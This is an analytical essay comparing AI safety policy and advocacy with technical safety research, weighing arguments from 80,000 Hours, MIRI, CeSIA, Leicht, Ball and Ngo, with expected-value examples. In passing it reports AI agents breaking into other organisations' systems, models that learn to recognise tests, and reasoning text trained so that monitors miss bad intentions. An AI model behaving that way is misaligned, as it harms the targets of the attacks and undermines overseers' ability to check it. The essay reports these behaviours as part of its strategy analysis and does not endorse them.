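80,000 Hours also knew of many technically skilled people who had moved into governance because they thought they could do more there. Their judgement supports the conclusion, but it is probably based on the other eight reasons.

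Some of these reasons also count against the case. More jobs make the field easier to enter, but each one filled makes it less neglected. Company lobbying creates a need for people on the other side but also lowers their chance of winning. The points about importance are more reliable because they do not depend on the political mood of 2024. That also means they explain less of the change that year, although 80,000 Hours thought some of them had become more plausible.

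The change was also smaller than "policy overtakes technical research" suggests. 80,000 Hours did not quantify its reasons, and it still expected technical research to be the best choice for many people. It announced the change in the week California's legislature passed SB 1047, when governments looked about as willing to act as ever. The governor vetoed the bill the following month.

The ranking no longer exists in that form. By June 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* was an unnumbered list of more than 20 careers that split governance into several parts. The six careers labelled "key bottleneck" were technical governance, US electoral politics, grantmaking, biosecurity, recruiting people into AI safety, and scaling up organisations. Technical safety research did not have the label, but neither did advocacy, congressional staffing or policy work in the federal government. The list therefore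 doesn't support a general claim that policy beats technical research.

The individual reviews are mixed too. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* rates government policy work "recommended" because putting ideas into practice is often harder than finding them, but warns that it carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other governance careers. Advocacy gets the lower rating of "sometimes recommended", depending on personal fit. Yet 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* calls the work neglected and cites a survey in which AI safety leaders named it the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance. The review also says that advocates often cannot tell whether they caused a result, and that the job market is still small.

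### MIRI's turn to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, made a more drastic change. It was one of the first organisations to work on alignment and had long concentrated on its theory. The first objective in its January 2024 strategy was an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans, followed by public communication and then research.

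MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons for focusing on policy, both about tractability. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments might agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) added a claim about importance: nothing less than a worldwide shutdown will keep misaligned AI from destroying humanity.

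People can come to put policy first because they have grown pessimistic about technical research, even if policy has become hardly any easier. Suppose someone thought that a given amount of alignment research had a 10% chance of averting disaster and the same amount of treaty work had a 1% chance. After a few bad years, they revise those estimates to 0.5% and 2%. Treaty work now looks four times as promising as alignment research, mainly because their estimate for alignment research fell twentyfold, while their estimate for treaty work only doubled. People who think current alignment methods may work could therefore agree with MIRI that governments had become more receptive and still reject its conclusion that policy should come first.

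If only a worldwide halt is enough, as MIRI holds, then the disclosure laws that California and New York passed in 2025 did little to reduce the risk, and their passage shows little about whether a halt is achievable. The record of the past three years is therefore a stronger argument for policy work for people with modest aims than for MIRI.

A commenter on MIRI's strategy post wondered whether staff hired for technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could switch to policy and outreach. MIRI has used some of those skills in treaty design. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team released an example international agreement, followed by notes on where to set limits on computing power and how to stop countries from running secret projects. Much of MIRI's other work is communication. Its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), reports six new technical governance papers, along with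 long interviews and an appearance on Fox News to connect Mythos with wider dangers.

### Triage after 2025

Brundage had once put research before advocacy, but in late 2024 he wrote that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025. That did not happen, and in early 2026 he lowered the goal in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*. He proposed concentrating on preventing the worst outcomes, such as an AI-assisted biological weapon that kills billions, a takeover by AI, or stable global totalitarian rule. Even if that succeeds, he thinks society will probably fail to prevent many lesser harms, possibly including terrorist attacks that kill thousands or millions.

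Brundage now aims lower because of what he thinks went wrong in 2025. The American state laws that passed require companies to publish a safety policy, but the policy doesn't have to be good, and nobody outside has to check whether the company follows it. Governments cut public health programmes that would help in a pandemic, and barely started on securing widely used software. They also created no demand for outside audits, so there are too few qualified auditors to cover hundreds of AI companies. Brundage would now settle for making sure that the seventh most capable company has the biggest risks under control, even if the seventieth does not. He has a stake in this, since he runs AVERI, which works on such audits, and he suggests it to readers who want to donate.

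Brundage calls the approach "80/20", meaning that 20% of the effort a better-prepared world would have made might remove 80% of the risk. If returns diminish that fast, the first fifth of the effort achieves sixteen times as much per unit as the rest. A late and understaffed field would then be an excellent place for one more person to work. But Brundage says he is not sure that so little effort can remove so much of the risk, and he does not estimate the odds.

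Events since then have partly gone his way. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors, but the federal compromise he wanted before the midterm elections was not reached. He had complained that "nothing happens in an election year" was a self-fulfilling prophecy among policy insiders. A lot did happen in 2026, but it came from the White House after Mythos, and Congress passed no frontier AI law.

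### Political will as the bottleneck

CeSIA's essay, the most ambitious current version of the argument, argues that political will, not research, now limits AI safety. Its author runs an organisation that tries to create political will, so he would benefit if funders agreed with him. He declares this at the start, calling it "either a conflict of interest or two years of data", and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly.

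He begins with known safety measures that are not being used. SaferAI, a group that rates how companies manage risk, gives its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score 59%. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would make dangerous pathogens harder to obtain, but screening is still not compulsory, although the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentions it. Competition discourages companies from adopting such measures voluntarily, so governments have to impose them. This argument has a limit, because a company that adopted every best practice in the industry would still fall about two fifths short of a full score.

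The author then sorts policymakers by what they believe, using a funnel that begins at Level 0, where a person has at least had a conversation about the risks. He roughly estimates that a third or more of the policymakers he has met in international forums have not reached Level 0. He thinks national legislatures are a little further along. In the US Congress, 40 current members, about 7%, have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. He puts those discussions at Level 0 or 1. He places about three members at Level 3, citing Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who introduced a bill to require testing of frontier systems, and Bernie Sanders.

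Only "a handful" of members had raised these risks in public by early 2023, and he says the number has doubled roughly every 5.5 months. Those figures are inconsistent, because going from five members to 40 by July 2026 takes three doublings in three and a half years, or one about every 14 months. The faster rate may describe only recent growth, and he wishes the trend were more solid. Half of Congress would have raised these risks in public after another 15 months at the faster rate, but only after more than three years at the slower one. The faster the count is already growing, the less obvious it is that the field needs many more advocates.

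CeSIA also ran a phrase search on 1,534 submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, an international consultation on AI governance, and found that fewer than 1% mentioned existential risk. A commenter then pointed out that about 7%, or around a hundred submissions, raised the closely related danger of losing control of AI, and the author added a correction. He still finds only about ten that mention extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). More than 200 call for "red lines" that AI must not cross.

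He takes the low count as a sign that people who worry in private keep quiet in public. A phrase search cannot show whether people are keeping quiet or simply are not worried, but he does have an example of the former. Around ten civil society groups, most of which had signed an earlier call for red lines, drafted a joint submission that named no specific risk because they feared officials would dismiss it. CeSIA argued for naming the risks and, when it lost the argument, sent its own submission.

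He proposes moving money and people into advocacy aimed at the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs he thinks will decide the outcome. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and he would like equal numbers, or even three advocates for every researcher. He would keep research that helps the campaign, such as demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, studies of which arguments persuade officials, and work on turning general concern into specific requirements. His proposal only changes the ratio within governance, so someone could accept all of it and still think the next dollar should go to technical safety research.

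### Objections to the CeSIA argument

The author answers several objections, some more convincingly than others.

- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, fears that early action will lock in bad rules. The author replies that they really disagree about the size of the danger. If a takeover by AI is about as likely as not, then inaction is much the greater risk. That is a poor answer for anyone who puts the chance at 1%.
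- Richard Ngo, who writes on AI safety, warns that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can backfire by encouraging a race or the founding of new AI companies. The author agrees to some extent, but says advocates now have specific requests to make, including support for enforcing the EU's code of practice.
- Open advocacy could cost an organisation its invitations to technical and diplomatic meetings. He admits that he feels this one personally. He suggests a division of labour between insiders and outsiders, and thinks Mythos has made frank talk less costly.
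- Super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on US elections, already campaign on AI. He answers that they are trying to reach voters and seldom reach the few hundred people he has in mind.
- Policymakers may have heard about AGI and rejected the idea. Ball reported after the AI summit in Delhi that in global policy circles people hear the term as an American imperialist notion. The author concludes that the message needs messengers who are independent of American companies. He adds that Ball changed some minds in Delhi, though Ball did it with a report in hand, which is a point in favour of research.
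- Political will may rise without help, in which case the real constraint will be checking that countries comply with an agreement. He expects it to rise too slowly, and thinks basic methods of verification are already good enough to start with.

### Can extra effort produce political will?

Even if political will is as scarce as the author believes, more advocates may not produce much of it. Calling political will a bottleneck means that having more of it would be very valuable, which is a claim about importance. The case for hiring an advocate also depends on how much political will that advocate would add, and it may be scarce because it is so hard to create.

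There is some evidence that small efforts can work. According to the essay, Samuel Buteau, the only person working on Canada for the advocacy group ControlAI, got members of parliament from several parties to sign a public statement and prompted a series of hearings on superintelligence. CeSIA believes it was the first organisation to brief three major international institutions on loss of control. If many policymakers have yet to have such conversations, the next few advocates could achieve a lot. But an advocate picked these cases, and holding hearings falls well short of passing a law.

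It also helps that there are few people to persuade. If 1,000 people each needed ten conversations, one advocate holding five a week would take about 40 years, and 20 advocates could finish in about two. This invented example assumes that officials will agree to meet, that the same people stay in office, and that ten conversations are enough. The author cites persuasion research that found small effects even from long personal conversations, and concludes that only repetition by several independent people will work.

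Mythos is the hardest case for his argument. He concedes that the model, and the White House meeting with Anthropic that followed, may have raised political awareness of cyber risk more than all civil society organisations combined. If so, the largest recent increase in political will came from a company's product, and someone might reasonably decide to save the money and wait for the next shock.

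He replies that a shock produces policy only where people are ready for it. He borrows three conditions from the activist Holly Elmore: people must already believe that such an event would show AI is dangerous, they must recognise it quickly when it happens, and it must point to an obvious next step. After Mythos, officials he met either accepted only the cyber risk or asked whether it was all hype. Trump's June order is also limited to cyberattacks.

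A simpler explanation for the order's narrow scope, though, is that officials responded to the danger Mythos had shown them. If so, more meetings about loss of control beforehand would not have made the order broader. We can't tell from Mythos which explanation is right. An event that demonstrated loss of control would be a better test, especially if some governments had heard arguments about that risk for years and others had not.

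People who believe AI is dangerous do not necessarily act on that belief either. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, yet licensing is still a proposal. People who accept the danger may still fear losing to a competitor or dislike a particular bill, and another briefing on the risk would not change that.

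Even with political will, lawmakers can pass the wrong rules. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the American opioid epidemic. Voters broadly wanted federal action, and Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022. The laws dealt mainly with prescription drugs, while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase. AI laws written in response to Mythos could go wrong in the same way if the next serious danger is not a cyberattack.

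## The case for holding back or changing course

Some doubts about pushing harder on AI policy come from people who take the dangers seriously. Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, wrote in December 2024 that there was strong evidence for the risks, but he thought safety advocates had sought binding rules too early and weakened their position for later.

### Costs first, benefits later

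The policy window opened in late 2022, before most of the dangerous capabilities existed. Advocates therefore had to ask for rules on future systems, such as models that could help with large cyberattacks or escape their users' control. Such rules would immediately give companies new paperwork but improve hardly anyone's life in the near term. Leicht thought these laws were bound to be unpopular.

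Advocates also lost credibility. They usually said that any one danger might never materialise, but officials who heard the case in a short meeting or through the press tended to remember only the frightening scenario. Engineered pathogens were an attractive example because they were easy to picture, and some decision-makers came to think that danger more urgent than it was. When later evidence suggested that current models posed limited biological risks, the advocates who had relied on the example lost standing.

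Opponents organised too. Many critics of California's SB 1047, including smaller companies and academics who favour openly available models, kept fighting the bill after its sponsors made real concessions. Leicht expected them to do better next time, because they now knew one another and which attacks worked. Allies could also be a liability. In Europe, safety advocates wanted rules for general-purpose models, so they helped rescue the whole AI Act, including provisions that industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, so critics could portray support for the bill as an attempt to protect jobs.

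Leicht would have used the policy window to increase funding for the new safety institutes and write them into law. The institutes had met little resistance, and he expected their advice to carry weight when the next window opened. Both have continued under new governments.

Advocates can reply that a bill with real obligations draws opposition whenever someone introduces it. If they had waited until 2027, the same companies would have hired the same lobbyists, and lawmakers might have asked why people who were so worried had proposed nothing for four years. On this view, much of the harm Leicht attributes to moving early would have occurred whenever advocates moved. The pathogen warnings are a better example of harm that came from the timing.

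His argument also depends on the dangers growing gradually, so that smaller accidents give governments another chance to act. He says it is less persuasive if capabilities jump. By November 2026 such a jump had become a practical worry. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported fears that AI could be training its own successors without human help as soon as the following summer. They called it premature to give up on policy. But on that schedule advocates would have little reason to save their credibility for a later window.

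### Why the 2023 method stopped working

Leicht's 2025 *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* argued that the approach behind the early successes was obsolete. In 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI and wanted someone to explain it. Safety advocates could do so and add their warnings. Leicht credits repeated meetings of this kind with persuading Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, to found the AI Safety Institute and hold the Bletchley summit. This complicates his earlier advice, because the institutions he admires came out of the same campaign whose drawbacks he lists.

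By 2025 politicians knew more about AI, but they also overestimated how much they knew. They knew who the experts were, and could look up which side a visitor had taken on SB 1047. Even if a proposal was framed in terms of national security, a Republican might recognise it as something Democrats had wanted the year before.

Leicht also thought safety advocates had no good way to make politicians care. Voters supported safety rules when pollsters asked, but did not name AI safety among their priorities. AI safety was linked closely enough to the Democrats to lose support when they lost, but the party had not adopted the issue and so would not necessarily act on it after winning. A third route was through the quiet deals both parties make on issues few people follow, which Leicht calls Secret Congress. Those deals require proposals that carry little political risk, and safety rules looked politically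 risky because they conflicted with deregulation and the race against China.

He concluded that renaming AI safety "AI security" would fool nobody unless advocates also gave up some of their old demands. He also concluded that they should avoid "poisoned wins", small victories that would tie them to unpopular laws. His examples included state AI bills, the strictest possible enforcement of the EU's rules, and alliances with opponents of data centres or with groups worried about jobs.

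### Leicht's predictions and the events of 2026

Leicht saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026 or 2028. His forecast for 2026 has held up fairly well. Democrats won both houses of Congress that November, yet Schneier and Sanders (2026) complained in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* that the party had presented no compelling plan on AI and that its leaders had dodged the subject. Two Democrats, Trahan and Schiff, wrote two of the three federal proposals on frontier AI, but these were individual efforts rather than a party platform.

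Leicht was also right in 2024 that medium-sized harms would probably raise awareness without help from advocates. In the summer after Mythos, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) used these incidents to argue for rules on how companies develop and test models. By 2025, though, Leicht had grown less confident of such warnings, writing in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that a wake-up call was becoming less likely to change the outlook for international agreements. Within about a year, the British prime minister was calling for such an agreement. No other government has signed one, so this counts against Leicht's reading of the mood more than against his forecast that no treaty would follow.

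The partisan label has proved weaker than he expected, at least in the Senate. In September 2026 John Thune, the Republican majority leader, said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*, 2026). The president disagreed, as the article's title indicates. Thune's remark to reporters does not mean a vote is near, and the next day Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive. Still, if Thune saw AI safety as a Democratic cause, he would have had an easy reason to reject guardrails.

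Leicht's warning about poisoned wins has held up worst so far. He doubted that laws in secondary jurisdictions could change what the leading companies do, and he feared that each one would give opponents more ammunition. California then enacted SB 53 with little of the uproar over SB 1047. In November 2026 it followed with proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and none of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws. The laws may still do little to reduce the risk, as he suspected, but there is not much sign that they have discredited their backers.

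The evidence on voters is harder to interpret. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collected five national polls in which 55% to 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Leicht had already granted that safety polls well but argued that people don't vote on it, and a question about the speed of AI can't test that claim.

One possible answer to his problem is to start from what people do worry about. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance rank relatively high among public concerns about AI, and suggests that these concerns could bring catastrophic risk onto the agenda. This approach would require a coalition close to the one Leicht advised against. It could give safety advocates the voters they lack, but it could also lead to a law that addresses layoffs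 but not the risk of losing control of AI.

### Working with the interest governments already have

Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, drew a milder conclusion from the same slump. Her *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* describes three ways to work in such a period. One is to try to raise political interest by making better arguments to officials or the public. She thinks it reasonable to assume that some people would care more if they knew more, but says this has limits.

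Another is to treat the level of interest as fixed and look for measures that reduce AI risk while serving some goal the government already has. Whittlestone insists that the second benefit must be real, because an advocate who smuggles a safety measure in under another heading is being dishonest. She gives three examples:

- AI tools that speed up vaccine development would reduce the danger from engineered pathogens and also appeal to a government that wants growth and innovation.
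- Government teams that test and monitor AI can warn of dangers, but they also help officials spot useful applications and foreign threats.
- Preparing for an AI-related emergency, such as a wave of cyberattacks on power or water systems, makes sense even for a government that doubts the more extreme risks.

Trump's June 2026 order fits this second approach surprisingly well, since its cyber tests and system for fixing software flaws came from a president who opposed AI regulation. Whittlestone picked the right kind of measure, though Mythos may well have prompted the order without anyone following her advice.

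The main weakness of promoting measures that serve a government's other goals is that the government may adopt them anyway, in which case the advocate has little counterfactual impact. Measures with no second benefit most need outside advocates. A limit on how fast AI capabilities may grow, for instance, would cost companies money and do little for economic growth or national pride.

Serving another goal can also change the advocate's own position. A commenter on Leicht's 2025 essay compares this to the American debate over a nuclear test ban in the 1950s. Scientists who wanted the ban for moral reasons had to support nuclear deterrence to be heard. Equally qualified scientists then questioned whether a ban was feasible or worthwhile, which weakened both the case for the ban and the public's view of scientists as objective. Someone who promotes AI testing as a way to beat China could have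 similar trouble when they next propose an agreement with China.

Whittlestone also suggests accepting that interest rises and falls, and preparing detailed plans for regulation that nobody would pass today. Leicht gives similar advice about international agreements, which he expects governments to make only in reaction to events. He notes that the great powers stopped their naval arms race in 1922, four years after the First World War, when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. He also cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a narrow agreement about one danger from one country. AI treaties would be even harder to negotiate in advance, because checking compliance could mean showing outsiders closely guarded models and training methods, and because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is for. A compromise on consumer protection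 may fail once leaders decide AI is a security matter.

Leicht therefore wants short, separable proposals that a crisis meeting could adopt quickly. MIRI's draft treaty for a worldwide halt is nearly the opposite. But Leicht acknowledges that his approach could fail, because the first serious accident might be a catastrophe that leaves no chance to hold a crisis meeting.

The return of interest in 2026 gave some idea of whether such plans were ready. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) found British ministers undecided about what to legislate. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, since it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law was an obstacle. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) called Congress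 unprepared and proposed a bipartisan commission like those that followed the Cold War and the September 11 attacks.

Both cases support Whittlestone's advice if the problem was a shortage of worked-out plans, but much less if the plans existed and politicians could not agree on one. The second explanation seems at least as likely in the United States, where members of Congress produced three fairly detailed proposals within weeks of the midterm elections.

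### Locking in the wrong rules

Leicht and Whittlestone both assume that it would be good for safety advocates to have more influence over policy. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is less sure. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%. Because he expects enormous changes, he distrusts rules written before anyone knows what those changes will be.

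Ball worries about path dependency, the tendency of early choices to restrict later ones. He thinks open models, which anyone can download and modify, might stop a handful of AI companies from gaining too much power over everyone else. If so, a law that suppressed open models would help create the future its supporters feared. He also admits that open models might turn out to be terrible, and he wants to avoid a decision that is hard to reverse while nobody can tell how they will turn out.

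Another of his examples concerns AI systems that keep learning while in use. Developers might achieve this by giving a model a much larger working memory, which would require little change to existing rules. They might instead have the model rewrite itself continually, and then a safety test done before release would no longer describe the system a month later. A law written for one approach could fail badly if developers took the other.

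Ball supports some early action. He says governments were right to prepare for quantum computers that can break today's encryption, because the threat is well defined and new encryption methods can counter it. He puts stronger defences against cyberattacks and pathogens in roughly the same category. His view of AI laws has also changed as the technology advanced. He opposed SB 1047, partly because its liability rules seemed premature. About a month after the bill's final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and Ball concluded that very capable systems were closer than he had thought. The next year he supported the narrower SB 53.

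Ball also expects politics to damage AI rules over time. According to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, where he is a board member, he distinguishes rules about how people use AI from rules about the models themselves. He fears that public employees and professions threatened by AI would gradually bend rules about models to protect their own positions.

The incidents of summer 2026 lend his argument some support. As MacCarthy and Beier point out, the systems that attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several government websites were still in development or testing. A law that required tests only before public release would not have covered them. But a law that covered development might have prevented some of the attacks, if Congress had passed it before they happened.

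Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, argued for moving early because new agencies and rules take time to set up, so a government that waits for the danger to become clear may be too late. He said acting sooner would also let officials see how a rule works and improve it. Wiblin doubted that a calmer moment would ever come, because AI will keep changing. He conceded that governments often pass a law and then leave it alone, which is what Ball fears. Ball answered that democratic government is meant to be reactive, and that being 60% or 70% sure of a prediction about the future is not enough to justify imposing policies on millions of people.

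Waiting can lock in bad rules too. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that when Congress passes no suitable law, officials stretch old laws written for other industries. Each workaround makes the next one harder, as hasty patches do in software. Biden's reporting duty, which rested on a 1950 statute about industrial production, fits this description. Ramzanali and Lenhart share Ball's dislike of badly fitting rules but conclude that Congress should create a new expert agency.

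### Campaigns that produce what they oppose

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, warns that alarm without concrete proposals can encourage new AI companies. The warning is part of his broader argument that campaigns tend to bring about the opposite of their goal, a pattern he calls "pessimization". An advocate who wants to prevent something has to explain why it matters, and some listeners will use the explanation for their own ends.

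Ngo argues that environmentalists made climate change worse by opposing nuclear power, and he can imagine AI safety backfiring in a similar way. Rules that concentrate control of AI could make a takeover easier, and limits on open models could slow research into how models work.

In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo had earlier raised a related worry about campaigns to pause AI development. He thought people who believe the technical problem is hopeless might start opposing useful safety research, just as some environmentalists oppose carbon capture because it might make people feel better without solving the "real problem". He did not ask the campaigners to stop, and said public advocacy for strong rules could be valuable. A commenter replied that technical work can also backfire, for example by drawing talented people into making AI more capable.

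*Pessimization is just ordinary failure* is the most thorough answer to Ngo. Its author thinks activists fail for familiar reasons: they face strong opponents, they make mistakes, and opportunists use their cause for other ends. For instance, people who dislike new buildings cite environmental concerns to oppose construction next door. None of this requires a special tendency to achieve the opposite of what one wants. The author also objects that Ngo compares real movements with an imaginary one that makes no errors, when he should compare them with whoever would have taken their place. The author suspects that without the AI safety community, the people thinking about advanced AI would mostly have been enthusiasts who hardly noticed the risks.

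Ngo accepted much of this, including that people could use his idea to demoralise anyone who attempts something difficult. Funders can still use what remains of his argument to check a proposed campaign for specific ways it could do harm. The argument does not establish that AI safety advocacy has done more harm than good so far, because nobody knows which AI companies would exist if the early advocates had kept quiet.

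### The case for light rules

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more concerned about the burden of regulation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the new Congress to want heavy regulation and Trump to threaten a veto. He sees this as an opening for a light law that addresses the main concerns without holding back innovation. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), he adds that a federal law would help only if it replaced state laws, because differing state rules are costly and confusing.

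Londono has also argued, in the Washington Examiner, that rigid rules could stifle the technology before anyone understands its benefits. In his view, more capable models will inevitably bring more risk, so a government that tightens the rules after each advance will keep making them harsher. Someone who thinks the risk is serious could accept this prediction and welcome it, since a safety policy is supposed to set stricter rules for more dangerous systems.

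Some legal scholars go further. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that laws written in response to new technologies tend to protect established companies and age badly, and that the centuries-old general principles of the common law can handle AI. But courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm, and they can compensate victims only if the defendant can pay. Ball, who is also sceptical of regulation, considers lawsuits inadequate for the worst cases, such as a terrorist using AI to start a pandemic.

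A more moderate position is to judge each rule by how well it fits a particular danger. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, asks where the risk arises and whether a proposed fix applies there, or merely gives officials broad power over anything called AI. Compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would do well by this standard. Loss of control over an AI system is harder to pin down. That danger arises from the model itself, so the narrowest fix may still be a rule about models.

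### When success does harm

If a measure would make things worse, a more effective campaign for it does more damage, so high tractability can be a reason for caution.

Suppose a licensing law would remove a tenth of the risk of an AI catastrophe but add half a percentage point to the chance of some equally bad outcome, perhaps by leaving a few companies in permanent control of AI. The table shows the change in the total chance of disaster, in percentage points, from a weak campaign that raises the law's chance of passing by 2 points and a strong one that raises it by 20.

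| Chance of catastrophe without the law | Effect of the law | Effect of a weak campaign | Effect of a strong campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4.5 | −0.09 | −0.9 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | +0.4 | +0.008 | +0.08 |

Someone who puts the risk at 50% could support this law while someone who puts it at 1% opposes it, even if they agree on everything else about the law and its politics. The opponent should therefore hope that AI policy is hard to influence.

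CeSIA's author attributed his disagreement with Ball to this kind of difference. Wiblin likewise suggested to Ball that the best single predictor of someone's views on AI governance is probably how plausible they find the loss-of-control scenario. Ball thinks that scenario is unlikely. He expects an AI that wanted power to pursue it by creating economic value, as successful companies do, and he thinks connecting AI to weapons and machinery will take many years.

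People who think the risk from AI is high can still accept Ngo's argument, because the harms he describes, such as setting off a race, would increase that risk. Suppose a law is equally likely to cut the risk by 10% or raise it by 15%. On average, it raises the risk by 2.5% of its starting level, whether that was 1% or 50%. Someone who thinks the risk is higher has more reason to oppose this law, because 2.5% of a larger risk is a greater harm. They can also accept Leicht's case, since he is arguing about when and how to press for rules.

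If researchers could find out in advance whether such a law would raise or lower the risk, advocates could campaign for it only when it would help. The strong campaign would then cut the risk by 1% on average, and the weak one by 0.1%. That knowledge is therefore worth ten times as much where policy is easy to influence. This weighs against CeSIA's proposal for up to three advocates per researcher, unless advocates already know which measures reduce the risk.

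## How policy work compares with technical research

A funder who doubts that any AI law would help can pay for technical safety research instead of policy work. Many people consider this the safer choice, and they have good reasons.

Technical results accumulate. If researchers find a way to catch a model lying, others can build on it for years, whoever wins the next election. Policies are easier to reverse, as when Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers by signing an order. A technical method also works as well in Beijing as in California, while most laws apply only in the jurisdiction that passed them.

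Technical research seldom provokes organised opposition. Smaller companies and academics fought SB 1047 because they expected it to burden them. A paper on how to monitor AI agents places no such burden on them, and a company can adopt the method without waiting for a law. Google built its April 2025 safety plan mainly around measures that engineers can easily add to their existing training methods.

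It is also easier to tell whether a technical project will do good or harm. Muehlhauser was unsure about this more often with governance grants. Technical work can still do harm. A method that makes models more reliable also makes them easier to sell and may speed up the race to build them. But when a technical project fails, the funder usually loses only the money.

A safer investment isn't necessarily a better one, though. A funder who wants the largest expected cut in risk should value a 5% chance of a gain twenty times as large just as much as a certain gain. A project that is likely to succeed may also belong to a plan that isn't. The forum post *We need breadth first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's plan to work. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43%.

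Technical research also has good and bad years. In 2023 researchers outside the leading companies had trouble getting access to models worth studying. By 2025 anyone could download many capable models, so outside research looked easier just as the Paris summit made policy look hopeless. New models can undo technical results, even though elections don't. A test that caught bad behaviour in one generation may miss it in the next if the models have learned to recognise the test.

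### Known methods that companies don't use

The main argument against funding more research is that companies leave much of the existing research unused. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reports survey responses from 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. On average, they agreed with each of the 50 proposed safety practices, and 98% agreed that companies should have third parties audit their models. More than three years passed before six companies promised the White House that they would each hire an external auditor by a fixed date.

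Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. He has said that five years ago he thought solving misalignment would take some deep new insight. He now thinks that about 40 known measures, none especially hard, would probably deal with most of the problem. But he has also become much more pessimistic about "how many things AI companies have the time/appetite to do".

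If Shlegeris is right, a new measure is worth little until companies apply more of the 40 already listed. His remark is an informal judgement, and it doesn't settle whether those measures would work on systems far more capable than people. It still carries some weight, because his own organisation produces such measures, which gives him some reason to think the world needs more of them.

Two cases show how this happens. In early 2025, Anthropic published its constitutional classifiers, filters that stop a model from helping with things like chemical weapons. In July 2026, other companies still had no ready-made version to install, so each company's small safety team had to build its own. The second case is about the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers can check this text for signs of bad intentions, but only if they never train the model to make the text look good.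 Anthropic has admitted that it did this kind of training by accident more than once. It already knew the rule and agreed with it, so the lapse wasn't due to a shortage of research.

Competition explains much of the rest, because it penalizes companies that take time over safety. A law that binds every company removes that penalty, which is the best reason to think that policy work makes technical research more valuable.

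But researchers can also get a method into use without a law, by making it cheaper. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of draft plans by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, explains that if the leading company finds a cheap way to align very capable AI, it can give the method to its competitors and they will use it. If the method is expensive to use, competitors who are racing hard will refuse it even if it is offered for free. Someone persuaded by Shlegeris's remark might therefore fund engineers to turn the 40 measures into free software instead of lobbying legislators.

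### Two ways to spend $5 million

A hypothetical example shows how policy work and technical research depend on each other. Suppose a $5 million campaign would raise the chance that a law passes by 5 percentage points, and the law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The campaign would then reduce the expected risk by 5% of 0.1, or 0.005 percentage points.

Suppose the same money would fund a research programme with a 20% chance of producing a new safety method. The method would cut the risk by 0.1 point if companies used it, and there is a 25% chance that they would. The expected reduction is again 0.005 point (20% × 25% × 0.1), so the funder has no reason to prefer either option.

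Now suppose the law would also raise the chance that the research is used from 25% to 75%. Once the law is in force, the research would remove 0.015 percentage points of risk, three times as much as before. The table shows how much risk each option removes in a few situations, in percentage points.

| Situation | Campaign | Research |
|---|---|---|
| The law has almost no chance without the campaign | 0.005 | 0.005 |
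| The law already has an even chance | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| The law is already in force | 0 | 0.015 |
| The law has almost no chance without the campaign, and ten finished methods are waiting for it | 0.030 | 0.005 |

The last row roughly matches the world Shlegeris describes. The law would raise the use of each finished method by 50 percentage points, which is worth 0.05 point per method if the methods' benefits add up. Adding the law's own effect brings the total to 0.6 point, and the campaign's share is 5% of that. The campaign is worth six times as much as the research because the law would put to use methods that earlier researchers have already developed.

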